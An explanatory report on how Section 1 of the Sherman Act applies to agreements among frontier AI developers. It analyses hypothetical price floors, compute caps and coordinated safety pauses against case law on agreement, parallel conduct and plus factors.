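# How Section 1 of the US Sherman Act applies to agreements among AI developers

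## What Section 1 forbids, who enforces it, and which developer agreements are at issue

Section 1 of the Sherman Act is the main rule in US federal law against agreements that restrict competition. Congress passed the *Sherman Act* in 1890 out of concern about trusts in oil and sugar, and courts have since applied Section 1 to products as varied as mattresses and football caps. It now matters to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI. Many people want these companies to slow down together, or at least agree on when a model is too dangerous to release. But joint decisions by competitors are suspect under antitrust law, which protects competition. On September 18, 2026, four paying users filed Buist v. Anthropic, a proposed class action alleging that those four developers had illegally agreed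 to slow down, as TechSpot reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026).

### The text and its elements

Section 1 makes illegal every "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade between US states or with other countries. The Supreme Court decided long ago that the Act bans only unreasonable restraints. Read literally, it would outlaw most business activity. Even a one-year lease of computer chips restrains trade, because nobody else can rent those chips that year. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives the example, in its guide to the antitrust laws, of two people who form a partnership. Their agreement restrains trade in some sense, but it may well be lawful.

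A plaintiff therefore has to prove concerted action, meaning that two or more separate firms acted together, and that their agreement unreasonably restrains trade. The restraint must also affect interstate or foreign commerce. Private plaintiffs must prove antitrust injury as well.

The commerce element is rarely hard to meet, since a company that sells a chatbot over the internet sells it in every state. Under Section 7, the Act covers conduct in foreign trade other than imports only if it has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on commerce inside the United States, on imports, or on a US exporter's business. An agreement between an American and a French developer to hold a model back everywhere would probably meet this test, because it would immediately affect American customers.

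The Clayton Act of 1914 lets anyone injured "in his business or property" by an antitrust violation sue, but the Supreme Court narrowed that right in Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat (1977) by requiring "antitrust injury." Bowling-alley operators had sued a large company for buying failing alleys nearby, seeking the profits they would have made had those alleys closed. The Court rejected their claim because their loss came from more competition, and antitrust law exists to prevent losses that come from less. A subscriber who pays more because developers fixed a price has suffered antitrust injury, but a rival developer outside the agreement has not, because it can raise its own price or pick up customers driven away by the higher one.

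### When several companies count as one

Section 1 requires at least two actors, and two companies do not always count as two actors. In the leading case, which concerned steel tubing, a manufacturer called Copperweld owned all of a subsidiary called Regal Tube. David Grohne, who had once run Regal, set up a competitor and ordered a tubing mill. Copperweld sent the mill's supplier a warning letter, the supplier backed out two days later, and Grohne's company opened nine months later than it could have. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired, and awarded about $2.5 million, which was tripled to about $7.5 million. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Copperweld Corp. et al. v. Independence Tube Corp* (1984), holding that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other under Section 1.

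Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that competition depends on "independent centers of decisionmaking", and that an agreement between competitors is dangerous because it removes some of them. A parent and its subsidiary have only one such center to begin with, as do two executives of one company, or a company and one of its divisions.

Burger acknowledged that this leaves a "gap" in the Act. A single firm with as much market power as two others combined can restrain trade as much as those two can by agreement, but Section 1 does not apply to it. Section 2, on monopolization, applies to a single firm only when it threatens to monopolize. Burger thought Congress had left the gap on purpose, because firms that had to defend every decision in court as reasonable would compete less hard. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented. He would have asked whether the conduct harmed competition, and thought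 that keeping a new rival out of the market for nine months plainly did. Stevens seems right on the facts, but the majority's rule is the law.

Section 1 therefore does not apply when a frontier developer decides alone to stop training, double its prices, or withhold a finished model for a year, whether it acts out of fear of catastrophe or greed. Google and its laboratory Google DeepMind likewise count as one firm. *Copperweld* does not extend this treatment to a cloud company and a developer in which it holds a minority stake, because the Supreme Court expressly declined to decide how the rule applies to partly owned affiliates.

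In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that comes near to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across the board) before OpenAI does. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that a bare promise to stop competing might be purely unilateral, and so outside Section 1. But the other project would presumably have to accept OpenAI's assistance, and the charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements". Putting the clause into practice would therefore involve two parties, and perhaps an unlawful agreement to limit output. The triggering conditions are so vague that this may never happen.

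In *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether Section 1 can apply to a joint body that competitors set up and run together. The league's 32 teams each own their names and logos. In 1963 the teams formed a company, NFL Properties, to license them, and in December 2000 they voted to let it grant exclusive licenses. Reebok received a ten-year exclusive license for headwear. American Needle, a cap maker that lost its license as a result, sued. The league argued that it was a single enterprise for licensing purposes, and two lower courts agreed.

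The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, in an opinion by Justice Stevens. The test is whether an arrangement, in substance, joins "separate economic actors pursuing separate economic interests". The teams were separately owned, and each could have licensed its own logo to a different cap maker, so they were still 32 decision-makers when they acted through a jointly owned company. The need to cooperate to produce football did not exempt them. Stevens observed that a nut is useless without a bolt, yet an agreement between nut makers and bolt makers still falls under Section 1. He added that a joint company under one management is, if anything, a better way to run a cartel, since the members find it harder to cheat on each other. A court still had to decide whether the Reebok license was reasonable before it could find the license illegal.

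Suppose the frontier developers founded a nonprofit safety institute with its own staff and board, and let it decide when each of them may release a model. Because they would still own their models separately and sell to the same customers, a court following *American Needle* would very likely treat the institute's decisions as agreements among its members. The institute's good purpose would not change that. A court would consider purpose later, when deciding whether the agreements were reasonable, and how much a good purpose would help even then is a hard question.

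### Who can bring a case, and what it can cost

Four kinds of plaintiff can act. The Justice Department enforces the Sherman Act directly, by criminal prosecution or by a civil suit for a court order. The FTC technically enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition", rather than the Sherman Act. The Supreme Court has held that every Sherman Act violation also violates Section 5, so the FTC can pursue the same conduct. It usually seeks a settlement first and, if that fails, holds a trial-like hearing before an administrative judge. It can hand evidence of crimes to the Justice Department, which alone can obtain criminal penalties.

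State attorneys general can sue for damages on behalf of their states' residents, and most states also have their own antitrust statutes. Businesses and individuals can sue too, and they bring most antitrust cases. A change of administration in Washington or a favorable statement from the Justice Department therefore gives developers only partial reassurance, because neither prevents a subscriber from suing.

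A corporation convicted under Section 1 faces a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual faces a fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison. The fine can rise to twice what the conspirators gained or twice what the victims lost, if either of those doubled sums is more than $100 million. Every violation is technically a felony, but in practice few violators face prosecution. The Department of Justice's *Antitrust Statutes*, a chapter of its archived manual for prosecutors, reserves criminal cases for "naked" or "per se" violations. A naked restraint, such as a plain agreement on prices, limits competition without serving any wider productive cooperation between the parties.

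For most companies, private damages are the bigger worry. Under the Clayton Act, a successful plaintiff recovers three times the actual loss, plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. The Maryland Attorney General's *Antitrust Handbook* explains the tripling as an incentive for injured parties to sue. State attorneys general also recover triple damages, as does the federal government when it is an injured customer, a real possibility for companies that sell AI to federal agencies. Plaintiffs have four years to sue. If the government has already won a case at trial, plaintiffs may use that judgment as prima facie evidence, which stands unless the defendant rebuts it.

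Liability is also joint and several, so a plaintiff may collect the whole judgment from any one conspirator. If four developers agreed to keep prices up and overcharged their customers by $200 million, the judgment after trebling would be $600 million, and each developer would owe all of it until it was paid, however small its own sales were. The Supreme Court held in Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials (1981) that a defendant who pays more than its share has no right under federal law to recover the excess from the others. A small laboratory that joined such an agreement with Google could therefore have to pay for overcharges on Google's sales as well as its own.

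This arithmetic helps explain why, as Felstead describes, developers may avoid even joint safety work that courts would probably uphold. When OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025, they used only models they had already released, and Felstead suggests that they may have done so out of fear of regulators.

### Rivals, suppliers and investors

A horizontal agreement is one between competitors at the same level of a market, such as two developers that sell rival chatbots. A vertical agreement is one between firms at different levels, such as a supplier and its customer. In *Copperweld*, the Supreme Court said that some agreements, such as horizontal price fixing, are so harmful that courts condemn them without asking about their effects. It also said that many vertical agreements may make a firm more efficient and better able to compete.

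Frontier developers compete to sell monthly subscriptions to individuals, larger negotiated contracts to companies, and model access to customers who build software on it. Those customers usually pay by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. Developers compete on timing as much as price, because one that releases a better model first can take customers from the others until they respond. All of this is horizontal competition, and an agreement among developers to reduce any part of it would be a horizontal agreement.

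The vertical agreements are for compute, the chips and data-center capacity that developers use to train and run models. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to the prospectus for its public share offering, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Its main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all compete with Anthropic in AI, have made significant investments in it, and buy its models. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic also arranged to use up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029 from SpaceX, whose owner, Elon Musk, also heads SpaceXAI. Anthropic has begun to lease data centers of its own to depend less on competitors, though Google and Amazon are among its largest infrastructure partners in potential financing.

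Barnett (2026) argues in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that such ties are mostly not a problem. Cloud companies are good at supplying money and machines, developers are good at building models, and the deals between them are typically non-exclusive, so no single supplier can cut a developer off. Anthropic, for example, uses several suppliers. Exclusive deals are more open to challenge. *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?* (Berin, Suzor and Cerione) describes an October 2025 class action over Microsoft's deal to be the exclusive provider of cloud computing to OpenAI. The claim is vertical, meaning that it concerns a supplier and its customer. The plaintiffs allege that the deal left ChatGPT short of compute, which raised subscription prices and made the product worse.

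When two companies compete in one market and trade with each other in another, it makes more sense to classify each promise as horizontal or vertical than to classify the whole relationship. If Google leases chips to Anthropic, the lease is vertical. A clause in that lease about what each company would charge the public for its models would be horizontal, and its place in a supply contract would not change that. Anthropic has also warned investors that its suppliers may learn things about its business and compute needs that could shape the suppliers' own competitive plans.

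### Three agreements and two questions

This report applies the law to three hypothetical agreements. All three are horizontal because the parties to each are the leading frontier developers.

- The price floor: the developers agree that none of them will charge less than a set price per token for its best model.
- The compute cap: they agree that for one year none of them will use more than a set amount of compute to train any single model.
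- The joint delay: each has a new model ready, and they agree that none will release it until six months have passed or every model has passed a common set of safety tests.

The price floor is an ordinary cartel agreement for a new product. The other two are pause agreements, in which developers agree to slow or stop training, or to delay release, for a time or until some condition is met. Their supporters would defend them as safety measures, but Felstead warns that a court could readily see a coordinated pause as a restriction of output, which is a classic cartel practice. Each developer could lawfully adopt any of these policies alone, but it can lose customers to developers that do not follow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October prospectus as making most of its proposals for slowing frontier development depend on the rest of the industry joining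 in.

A court would ask two questions about each agreement. The first is whether the companies actually agreed or each decided on its own. The second is whether to apply the per se rule, which condemns some kinds of agreement outright, or the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's actual effect on competition. In *American Needle*, the Supreme Court called the first question "different from and antecedent to" the second.

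A dispute over the price floor would be almost entirely about the first question, whether the developers had an agreement, because nobody publishes a price-fixing agreement and there is little left to argue about once a plaintiff has proved one. A dispute over the compute cap or the joint delay could be about either question. If the developers signed a pause agreement and announced it publicly, its existence would be beyond dispute and the case would depend on the second question. If they merely slowed down at about the same time, after each had said in public that it would like the others to slow down too, a plaintiff would first have to prove that they had agreed to do so.

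## What counts as an agreement, and what is only parallel conduct

The Sherman Act does not define an agreement, so courts have had to. Companies can violate Section 1 without signing anything or even meeting. Parallel conduct (similar behavior by competitors at about the same time) is not in itself an agreement, so companies can watch each other closely and charge the same high price for years without breaking the law. The hard cases are those in which several firms do the same thing, each because it expects the others to.

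### The Supreme Court's definitions

The older definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's 1946 decision in *American Tobacco Co. v. U. S.* A jury had convicted the three big U.S. cigarette makers, American, Liggett and Reynolds, of conspiring to control their trade, although the government had found no written or express agreement. The Court said the government did not need one, because a jury may find a conspiracy if the companies had "a common design and understanding, or a meeting of minds", and may infer this from their dealings with each other as well as from their words.

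The evidence showed that Reynolds raised the list price of Camels from $6.40 to $6.85 a thousand on June 23, 1931, during the Depression, when tobacco farmers were getting their lowest prices since 1905. American and Liggett raised their leading brands to the same price that day. American's president said his reason was "the opportunity of making some money". Liggett's officials said they thought the increase was a mistake, but that the other two would outspend them on advertising if they did not follow. When dealers heard of one company's increase and tried to stock up on the others' brands at the old price, those companies refused to fill the orders until they had raised their own prices. The three also stayed away from any new tobacco auction unless all of them attended, and they consulted each other about which towns should get one.

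Much of this would be weaker evidence today. In *Tacit Agreement Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act*, Page (2017) argues that modern courts would attribute the identical price changes to mere interdependence, meaning that each firm chose its price based on what it expected the others to do. He also says the Court inferred an agreement from the price changes alone, but that description seems too strong, given the consultations about auctions. Lawyers quote the definition even though it was something of an aside. According to *The Seminal Conspiracy Cases*, a set of teaching notes, the Court had agreed to review only whether monopolization requires the actual exclusion of competitors.

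The newer definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Monsanto Co. v. Spray-Rite Service Corp.* (1984). In 1968, Monsanto declined to renew the distributorship of Spray-Rite, a price-cutting herbicide distributor, after other distributors complained about it. The Court held that complaints followed by a termination do not prove an agreement, because distributors often complain about price cutters. The plaintiff must show "a conscious commitment to a common scheme designed to achieve an unlawful objective".

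Spray-Rite had enough evidence of an agreement to keep its $10.5 million judgment against Monsanto. Monsanto had warned price-cutting distributors that they would not get enough of its new corn herbicide unless they charged the suggested price. When one refused, Monsanto complained to the distributor's parent company, which told the distributor to comply. The distributor then told Monsanto that it would charge the suggested price.

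Under a footnote in *Monsanto*, a distributor does not enter an agreement merely by charging the manufacturer's suggested price. The manufacturer must have sought its assent, and the distributor must have communicated it. So a manufacturer may announce a price and cut off anyone who charges less, and a distributor may go along to keep its supply, without forming an agreement. If the manufacturer asks for an assurance and gets one, they have an agreement, even though the distributor charges the same price either way. *Monsanto* concerned a vertical agreement, but courts also apply its definition to competitors.

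### An invitation, then matching conduct

Competitors can reach an agreement without replying to a proposal in words. The leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States* (1939). R. J. O'Donnell managed Interstate, a Texas cinema chain that was losing customers to cheaper theaters showing the same films later. In July 1934 he wrote to eight distributors, which together handled about 75 percent of first-class feature films in the United States. He said Interstate would keep showing their best films at 40 cents or more only if they stopped later-run theaters from showing those films for less than 25 cents or in double features. Most of those theaters charged 15 cents or less. O'Donnell listed all eight distributors as addressees on every copy of the letter.

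All eight distributors imposed both restrictions in the same four Texas cities, with one easily explained exception. None accepted a similar demand for the Rio Grande Valley. The government had no direct testimony that the distributors had agreed with each other, but the Supreme Court upheld the finding that they had. Each knew that the other seven were considering the same proposal. A distributor risked losing the independent theaters' business if it accepted alone, but could expect higher profits if all eight accepted. Justice Harlan Stone wrote that "it taxes credulity" to suppose that they had all changed their business so drastically without an understanding that all would join.

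Stone also wrote that, even without an agreement among the distributors, it was enough that they joined the scheme "knowing that concerted action was contemplated and invited". Competitors can therefore form an agreement under Section 1 by doing what an invitation proposes when each knows the others have received it. Three justices dissented because they thought the evidence was too weak.

### When parallel conduct is lawful

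Some of the same film companies were defendants again in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Theatre Enterprises, Inc. v. Paramount Film Distributing Corp.* (1954). The owner of the Crest, a modern theater six miles from downtown Baltimore, asked each distributor for first-run films. Each refused and kept its first-run films for the eight downtown theaters. The owner argued that this uniform conduct was an agreement as a matter of law, which would have left the jury to decide only damages. The Court disagreed, saying that it had never held that parallel behavior conclusively establishes an agreement, and that "conscious parallelism" had "not yet read conspiracy out of the Sherman Act entirely."

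Each distributor had a reason to refuse that did not depend on what the others did. The Crest's drawing area was less than a tenth of a downtown theater's, so an exclusive first run there would have earned less money. In *Interstate Circuit*, by contrast, accepting the proposal alone was risky. *Theatre Enterprises* therefore does not fully settle what happens when a firm acts only because it expects its rivals to do the same.

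Tacit collusion, in which the firms in a concentrated market reach a high price by recognizing their interdependence, is "not in itself unlawful". The usual authority for this is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993). Liggett, which sold generic cigarettes, claimed that Brown & Williamson was selling generics below cost to punish it into raising prices, after which all the cigarette companies would enjoy high prices without having to agree on them. The Court rejected the claim. Brown & Williamson had only 11 or 12 percent of the market, so to recover each $1 it spent on the scheme, it would have had to generate about $9 in excess profits, with the other $8 going to competitors. The Court's statement about tacit collusion was an aside, because Liggett had sued under a price discrimination statute rather than Section 1. But the Court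 repeated the point in a Section 1 case, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), and it is now settled law.

The terms are confusing. Tacit *collusion* is lawful, but a tacit *agreement* is not, because the Supreme Court said in Twombly that Section 1 covers an agreement "tacit or express". Federal judge Cecilia Altonaga concluded that the word "tacit" was included in Twombly by mistake and that only express agreements count. The federal appeals court in Boston took the opposite view in a case about gas stations on Martha's Vineyard. The stations argued that a few isolated sellers who post their prices on signs can follow each other's prices without secret meetings. The court found their conduct lawful but held that tacit agreements are still illegal.

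Page offers the clearest way to distinguish an agreement from parallel conduct. He argues that firms form a tacit agreement when they communicate their intentions to each other in ways that do nothing for customers, then show their assent by acting accordingly. In an express agreement, they exchange assurances before they act. If they only watch and anticipate each other, they have no agreement. This is a scholar's reconstruction, and courts usually do not try to define a tacit agreement, but it fits *Interstate Circuit* well.

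### Why silence can be enough to keep prices high

Economists use a repeated game to explain how firms can do this. Suppose four equal developers sell interchangeable models and, at a high price, make a total profit of $100 million a month, or $25 million each. Any one of them could cut its price slightly, take every customer, and earn $100 million this month. But the others would then cut their prices too, and nobody would make a profit again.

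Whether a developer gains by cheating depends on how much it values future profits. Let d be the value today of a dollar of next month's profit. It is less than one because money received later is worth less and the market may not last. If everyone keeps the high price, each developer's profits are worth 25 + 25d + 25d² + … = 25/(1 − d) million dollars today. Cheating is worth $100 million, so keeping the high price is at least as profitable when d is 0.75 or more.

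For n firms and a total monthly profit P, each firm compares (P/n)/(1 − d) with P, so the high price can last if

d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.5 for two firms and 0.9 for ten, which is one reason a market with few sellers is more worrying. None of this requires the firms to communicate with each other.

Now suppose that the others take k months to notice the cheating. The cheater collects the whole profit in each of those months, worth P(1 − dᵏ)/(1 − d), and the condition becomes

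dᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With four firms and three months, the high price lasts only if d is at least about 0.91. At d = 0.9, keeping the price is worth $250 million to a firm and cheating is worth $271 million, so firms cheat and the high price doesn't last.

The speed of detection matters because developers publish some prices and negotiate others. If one developer cuts its public price per token, the others know within hours. A secret discount for a large corporate customer is much harder to spot, since rivals may learn only that they lost the contract. Suppose d is 0.97, which roughly corresponds to a 3 percent chance each month that a new model upends the market. Four developers could then sustain a high price if cheating stayed hidden for nine months, but not if it stayed hidden for ten. A confidential one-year contract could easily hide it for longer than that. A developer that discounts to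 only a few customers gains less than the formula implies, but it also keeps its full margin on its other customers.

Cigarette companies raised their list prices twice a year from 1986 to 1989 while also offering coupons, giveaways and rebates. In *Brooke Group*, the Court refused to infer coordination from list prices that consumers did not pay. Matching public prices for AI models would likewise be weak evidence of what big customers pay. If negotiated prices also stayed uniformly high, silent interdependence would be a less convincing explanation.

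Cheating on a slowdown is more like giving a secret discount than cutting a public price. Rivals cannot easily see a training run and may learn of it only when the model is released months later. A developer that cheats may also gain a lasting technical lead, which the formula leaves out. A slowdown should therefore be harder to sustain than a high price when rivals only watch one another and do not communicate.

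The model also doesn't explain how firms reach a high price. A high d means only that a high price can last, and the firms could just as well compete hard every month. Something has to get them from the low price to the high one, and talking helps.

### The dispute over whether interdependence should count

If silent coordination hurts customers as much as a cartel does, why should it be legal? Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor who later ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, gave the classic answer in 1962. His argument runs roughly as follows:

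1. When a market has only a few sellers, a rational seller has to consider how the others will respond to its price.
2. Sellers who do this may arrive at a high price without communicating.
3. The law should not punish a firm for doing what any rational firm in its position would do.
4. Even if it did, no court could write a sensible order against it, because the order would have to tell firms to ignore their competitors.

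Turner conceded that it was "not at all preposterous" to call such pricing a tacit agreement. His argument depends on the third and fourth premises, not on the definition of "agreement". The fourth has influenced judges the most. In 1988 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, asked how one could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors".

A few years after Turner's position appeared, Richard Posner attacked it, arguing that tacit collusion is an agreement under Section 1. In his view, a firm with few competitors charges a high price by choice, holding back sales that would be profitable in the short run. A seller that raises its price in the hope that others will follow is in effect making an offer, and a rival that follows accepts it, so there is a meeting of minds. Because the firms have a choice, fines and damages can deter them. They can comply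 by selling more whenever the price is above their costs, so no court has to order them to act irrationally.

Louis Kaplow, an economist and lawyer at Harvard, made a related critique in a 2013 book. He argued that phrases like "meeting of the minds" cannot separate lawful from unlawful conduct, because they also apply to firms that merely predict each other's behavior. Customers pay the same inflated price whether or not the sellers talked. The firms best placed to coordinate also have the least need to talk, so a rule that depends on communication misses some of the most harmful cases. On remedies, he noted that courts already punish ordinary cartels with fines and damages, and that calculating those damages already requires estimating what the competitive price would have been. Kaplow declined to recommend a single rule, because he thought the best one would depend on evidence that nobody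 yet has.

In a 2014 review of Kaplow's book, Posner retreated from his earlier position, writing that he had not sufficiently appreciated Turner's doubts about the remedy. The next year, as a judge in a case about the price of text messages, he asked how a seller in a concentrated market could choose a lawful price if tacit collusion were illegal, and whether it would have to prove that its price only just covered its costs.

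Page replies instead that firms can refrain from telling rivals their plans, even though they cannot help thinking about those rivals. Banning communication that does nothing for customers does not hurt them, and it prevents some of the harm from coordination, because communication makes coordination more successful.

Kaplow seems right about the harm, and right that "meeting of the minds" does not separate agreement from parallel conduct. But a rule is not much use if firms cannot tell how to obey it, and his critics are more persuasive on that point. The courts have sided with Turner. Under current law, developers that slow down because each expects the others to do so have not made an agreement, though they would have under Posner's early view.

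### Four cases among developers

Suppose Google raises the published price of its best model from $10 to $12 per million tokens, and Anthropic follows the next morning. This is interdependence, and it is lawful even if Google was counting on Anthropic to follow. It would be an agreement if Google had first called Anthropic to ask whether it would match the increase, Anthropic had said yes, and both had then raised their prices. A public announcement could also make it an agreement in some circumstances. For example, Google might announce that it will keep the price at $12 only if Anthropic raises its price too. Customers need to know the new price, but they have no use for that condition.

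Next, suppose thieves steal the weights of one developer's model, the files needed to run it, and four developers each delay their next release to check their own security. This is closer to *Theatre Enterprises*. Each has a good reason to wait whatever the others do, so the delays are not even interdependent. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, likewise sees little legal concern when each laboratory decides for itself, even under public pressure. Telling each other how the thieves got in would not by itself be an agreement to delay. But if their security chiefs promised each other on a call that nobody would release before March, that would be an agreement, even though each company had a good reason to wait anyway. If one developer finished its repairs in January and kept waiting, it would be easier to believe that they had made such a promise.

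A conditional promise is harder to classify. One developer says publicly, "We will pause if the others verifiably do," and the others pause. (Anthropic has said something close to this, though as an expectation and not a promise.) In one sense, the speaker has only described interdependence, since any seller in a concentrated market could truthfully say that it would keep its price high if its rivals did. But the statement also looks much like O'Donnell's letter, because it proposes joint action, every developer knows that the others have heard it, and pausing alone would be costly.

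If all four developers make the same conditional promise to pause, they keep their word whether all of them pause or none does. The promises alone therefore don't start a pause, and the legal answer may depend on what does. If one developer stops without seeking any assurance, and the others see this and stop too, they resemble firms following a price leader, which is lawful. If they privately settle on a date, they have an agreement.

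In the case as stated, the others heard the promise and then acted before the speaker did. In contract law, the promise could be an offer that people accept by performing, like a reward for finding a lost dog. The question under the *Monsanto* footnote is again whether the speaker was seeking the others' assent or just announcing how it would respond to them. The U.S. Supreme Court considered a conditional assurance in a 1960 case about the drug company Parke, Davis, which had told retailers that if each of them kept to the company's suggested prices, one of their main competitors would too. The Court found an unlawful combination.

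Page gives less weight to communications that also serve listeners other than rivals, and a statement about the dangers of AI plainly interests lawmakers and the public. A court would therefore probably hesitate to infer an agreement from one public statement and some later pauses, especially if each developer had its own reasons to stop. The word "verifiably" makes the position much riskier, because verification probably means inspectors, shared records or access to data centers, which developers can hardly arrange without agreeing to it. As Felstead observes, the features that would make a pause work, such as commitments, verification and penalties for defectors, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

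Finally, suppose all four developers sign one text. If it says that none of them will release a new model for six months, it is an express agreement even if they call it voluntary or non-binding, because Section 1 does not require an enforceable contract. It also does not require the developers to carry out the plan, since the Supreme Court held in Nash v. United States (1913) that a conspiracy under the Act needs no act beyond the agreement itself. If the four instead sign a letter asking Congress to require a pause, they have agreed only to ask for one, and each remains free to release its model the next day. They would have a pause agreement if they also promised each other, in the letter or privately while drafting it, to hold their models back until Congress acted.

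### Invitations that nobody accepts

An invitation to collude that the other side turns down is not an agreement, so it does not violate Section 1. In the best-known example, Robert Crandall, the president of American Airlines, called Braniff's president in 1982, told him to raise his fares by 20 percent, and promised to raise American's the next morning. Braniff's president taped the call and did not accept. The Justice Department sued for attempted monopolization under Section 2, and an appeals court let the case proceed because the two airlines together dominated important routes out of Dallas. Most pairs of competitors have a smaller combined share of their market.

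Even without an agreement, the FTC can act under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, one of the two companies that published coupon inserts for American newspapers. On a 2004 earnings call, Valassis had described the prices at which it would stop fighting for its rival's customers and said it would return to the price war if the rival did not cooperate. Investors were a legitimate audience, but the FTC alleged that Valassis meant the level of detail for its rival. Cases like this have nearly always settled, so courts have had little chance to say how far the theory extends. The consequences are also milder than under Section 1, because the FTC can order a company to stop, but private plaintiffs cannot sue under Section 5 and there are no triple damages.

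It would be easy to bring such a case against a developer that privately proposed a price floor to a rival and got no answer. A case over a public offer to pause if others pause is more doubtful, even though the offer also invites competitors to restrict output. Rivals have little to accept if the offer leaves open which models it covers, when the pause would start and how long it would last. An offer with a start date, a list of models and a threat to resume at full speed if anyone refused would look much more like what Valassis told its investors.

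## How courts infer an agreement: parallel conduct and plus factors

Companies that make an illegal agreement rarely write it down, so most plaintiffs have to ask a court to infer one from how the companies behaved. They usually start with parallel conduct, which is never enough alone. They also need plus factors, which are other evidence that makes an agreement more likely than independent choice. Interdependence, where companies take each other's likely reactions into account without agreeing, counts as independent choice here. How strong the plus factors must be depends on the stage of the case.

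### Getting past a motion to dismiss

A defendant can try to end a case at the start by moving to dismiss the complaint. The judge then assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. This test used to be easy for plaintiffs to pass. *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (Justice David Souter, 2007) made it harder by requiring them to allege enough facts to make an agreement plausible, not merely possible.

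In *Twombly*, telephone and internet subscribers sued four regional phone companies that they said controlled at least 90 percent of local telephone service in the 48 contiguous states. A 1996 law required the four to share their networks with new competitors. The subscribers alleged that all four obstructed these competitors, for example by giving them poor connections, and that none seriously tried to enter another's territory. The chief executive of Qwest, one of the four, had said that doing so might be "a good way to turn a quick dollar" but that this didn't make it right.

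Souter saw an innocent explanation for both kinds of conduct. Each company had reason to resist the newcomers whatever the others did, because the law made it subsidize its own competitors. And companies that had long been government-approved monopolies would naturally stay in their own territories, "expecting their neighbors to do the same thing". The subscribers also named no person, place or date for the supposed agreement.

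An alleged agreement can be plausible without being probable, and Souter wrote that a case may go ahead even if a "savvy judge" doubts that the plaintiff will ever prove it. He worried mainly about the cost of discovery, the stage at which the parties hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Discovery can account for as much as 90 percent of the cost of a case, and a defendant may settle a weak claim to avoid it. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought the trial judge could have kept the cost down by first allowing discovery only on whether a conspiracy existed. He had a point, because the evidence of a secret agreement is usually in the defendants' own files.

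Three years later, customers who paid per text message did get past this stage. They alleged that four carriers with 90 percent of the US market had exchanged price information at trade association meetings. They also alleged that, while costs were falling steeply, the carriers all replaced their varied and complicated pricing structures with a uniform one, then raised prices by a third at the same time. Posner (2010), in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation*, found an agreement plausible on these facts. He contrasted them with a claim that thousands of children had fixed the price of lemonade at their summer stands, which any court would reject as implausible. He read *Twombly* to require a more than negligible chance that the claim is valid, though that chance can be lower than a plaintiff would need at trial.

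### Summary judgment

After discovery, a defendant can ask for summary judgment, which ends the case without a trial if no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff. In the leading case, *Matsushita Electric Industrial Co. v. Zenith Radio Corp.* (1986), American television makers claimed that their Japanese competitors had conspired for about twenty years to sell at a loss in the United States, drive the Americans out, and then charge monopoly prices. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must present evidence that "tends to exclude the possibility" that the defendants acted independently. If the alleged conspiracy makes no economic sense, the plaintiff needs more persuasive evidence than usual.

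The words "tends to" mean that a plaintiff does not have to rule out every innocent explanation, only to offer evidence that makes innocence less likely. The Court was strict because a mistaken finding would have punished companies for charging low prices, which customers like. *Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law* (Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues, 2011) argues that this concern should count for less when the alleged agreement is to raise prices or cut output. Both the price floor and the pause agreements would be of that kind. Developers accused of a joint delay would presumably reply that a mistaken finding would make companies afraid to hold back a dangerous model.

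The text-message customers lost at summary judgment after three years of discovery, and Posner upheld the ruling in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation* (2015). Prices had risen in ten separate increases between 2005 and 2008, from as little as 2 cents a message to 20, rather than in the sudden, simultaneous change the customers had alleged. For most of that time, T-Mobile charged 5 cents less than Sprint.

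Each carrier also had good reasons to raise its price alone. By then, most people who sent many messages had moved to monthly plans, and the remaining customers sent so few that they hardly noticed an increase. When Sprint went from 10 cents to 15, it expected the vast majority of them to pay about 74 cents more a month. A T-Mobile employee observed that having the "lowest messaging rates on the planet" was not winning the company more customers. The carriers had little reason to risk prosecution by fixing prices in a small, shrinking part of their business while leaving themselves free to compete on monthly plans. Posner concluded that the evidence was "equally consistent with independent parallel behavior".

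### Trial, and why direct evidence is different

If a civil case reaches trial, the plaintiff must persuade the jury that an agreement more likely than not existed. In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove the agreement beyond a reasonable doubt. Under *Theatre Enterprises*, parallel conduct alone does not require a jury to find an agreement.

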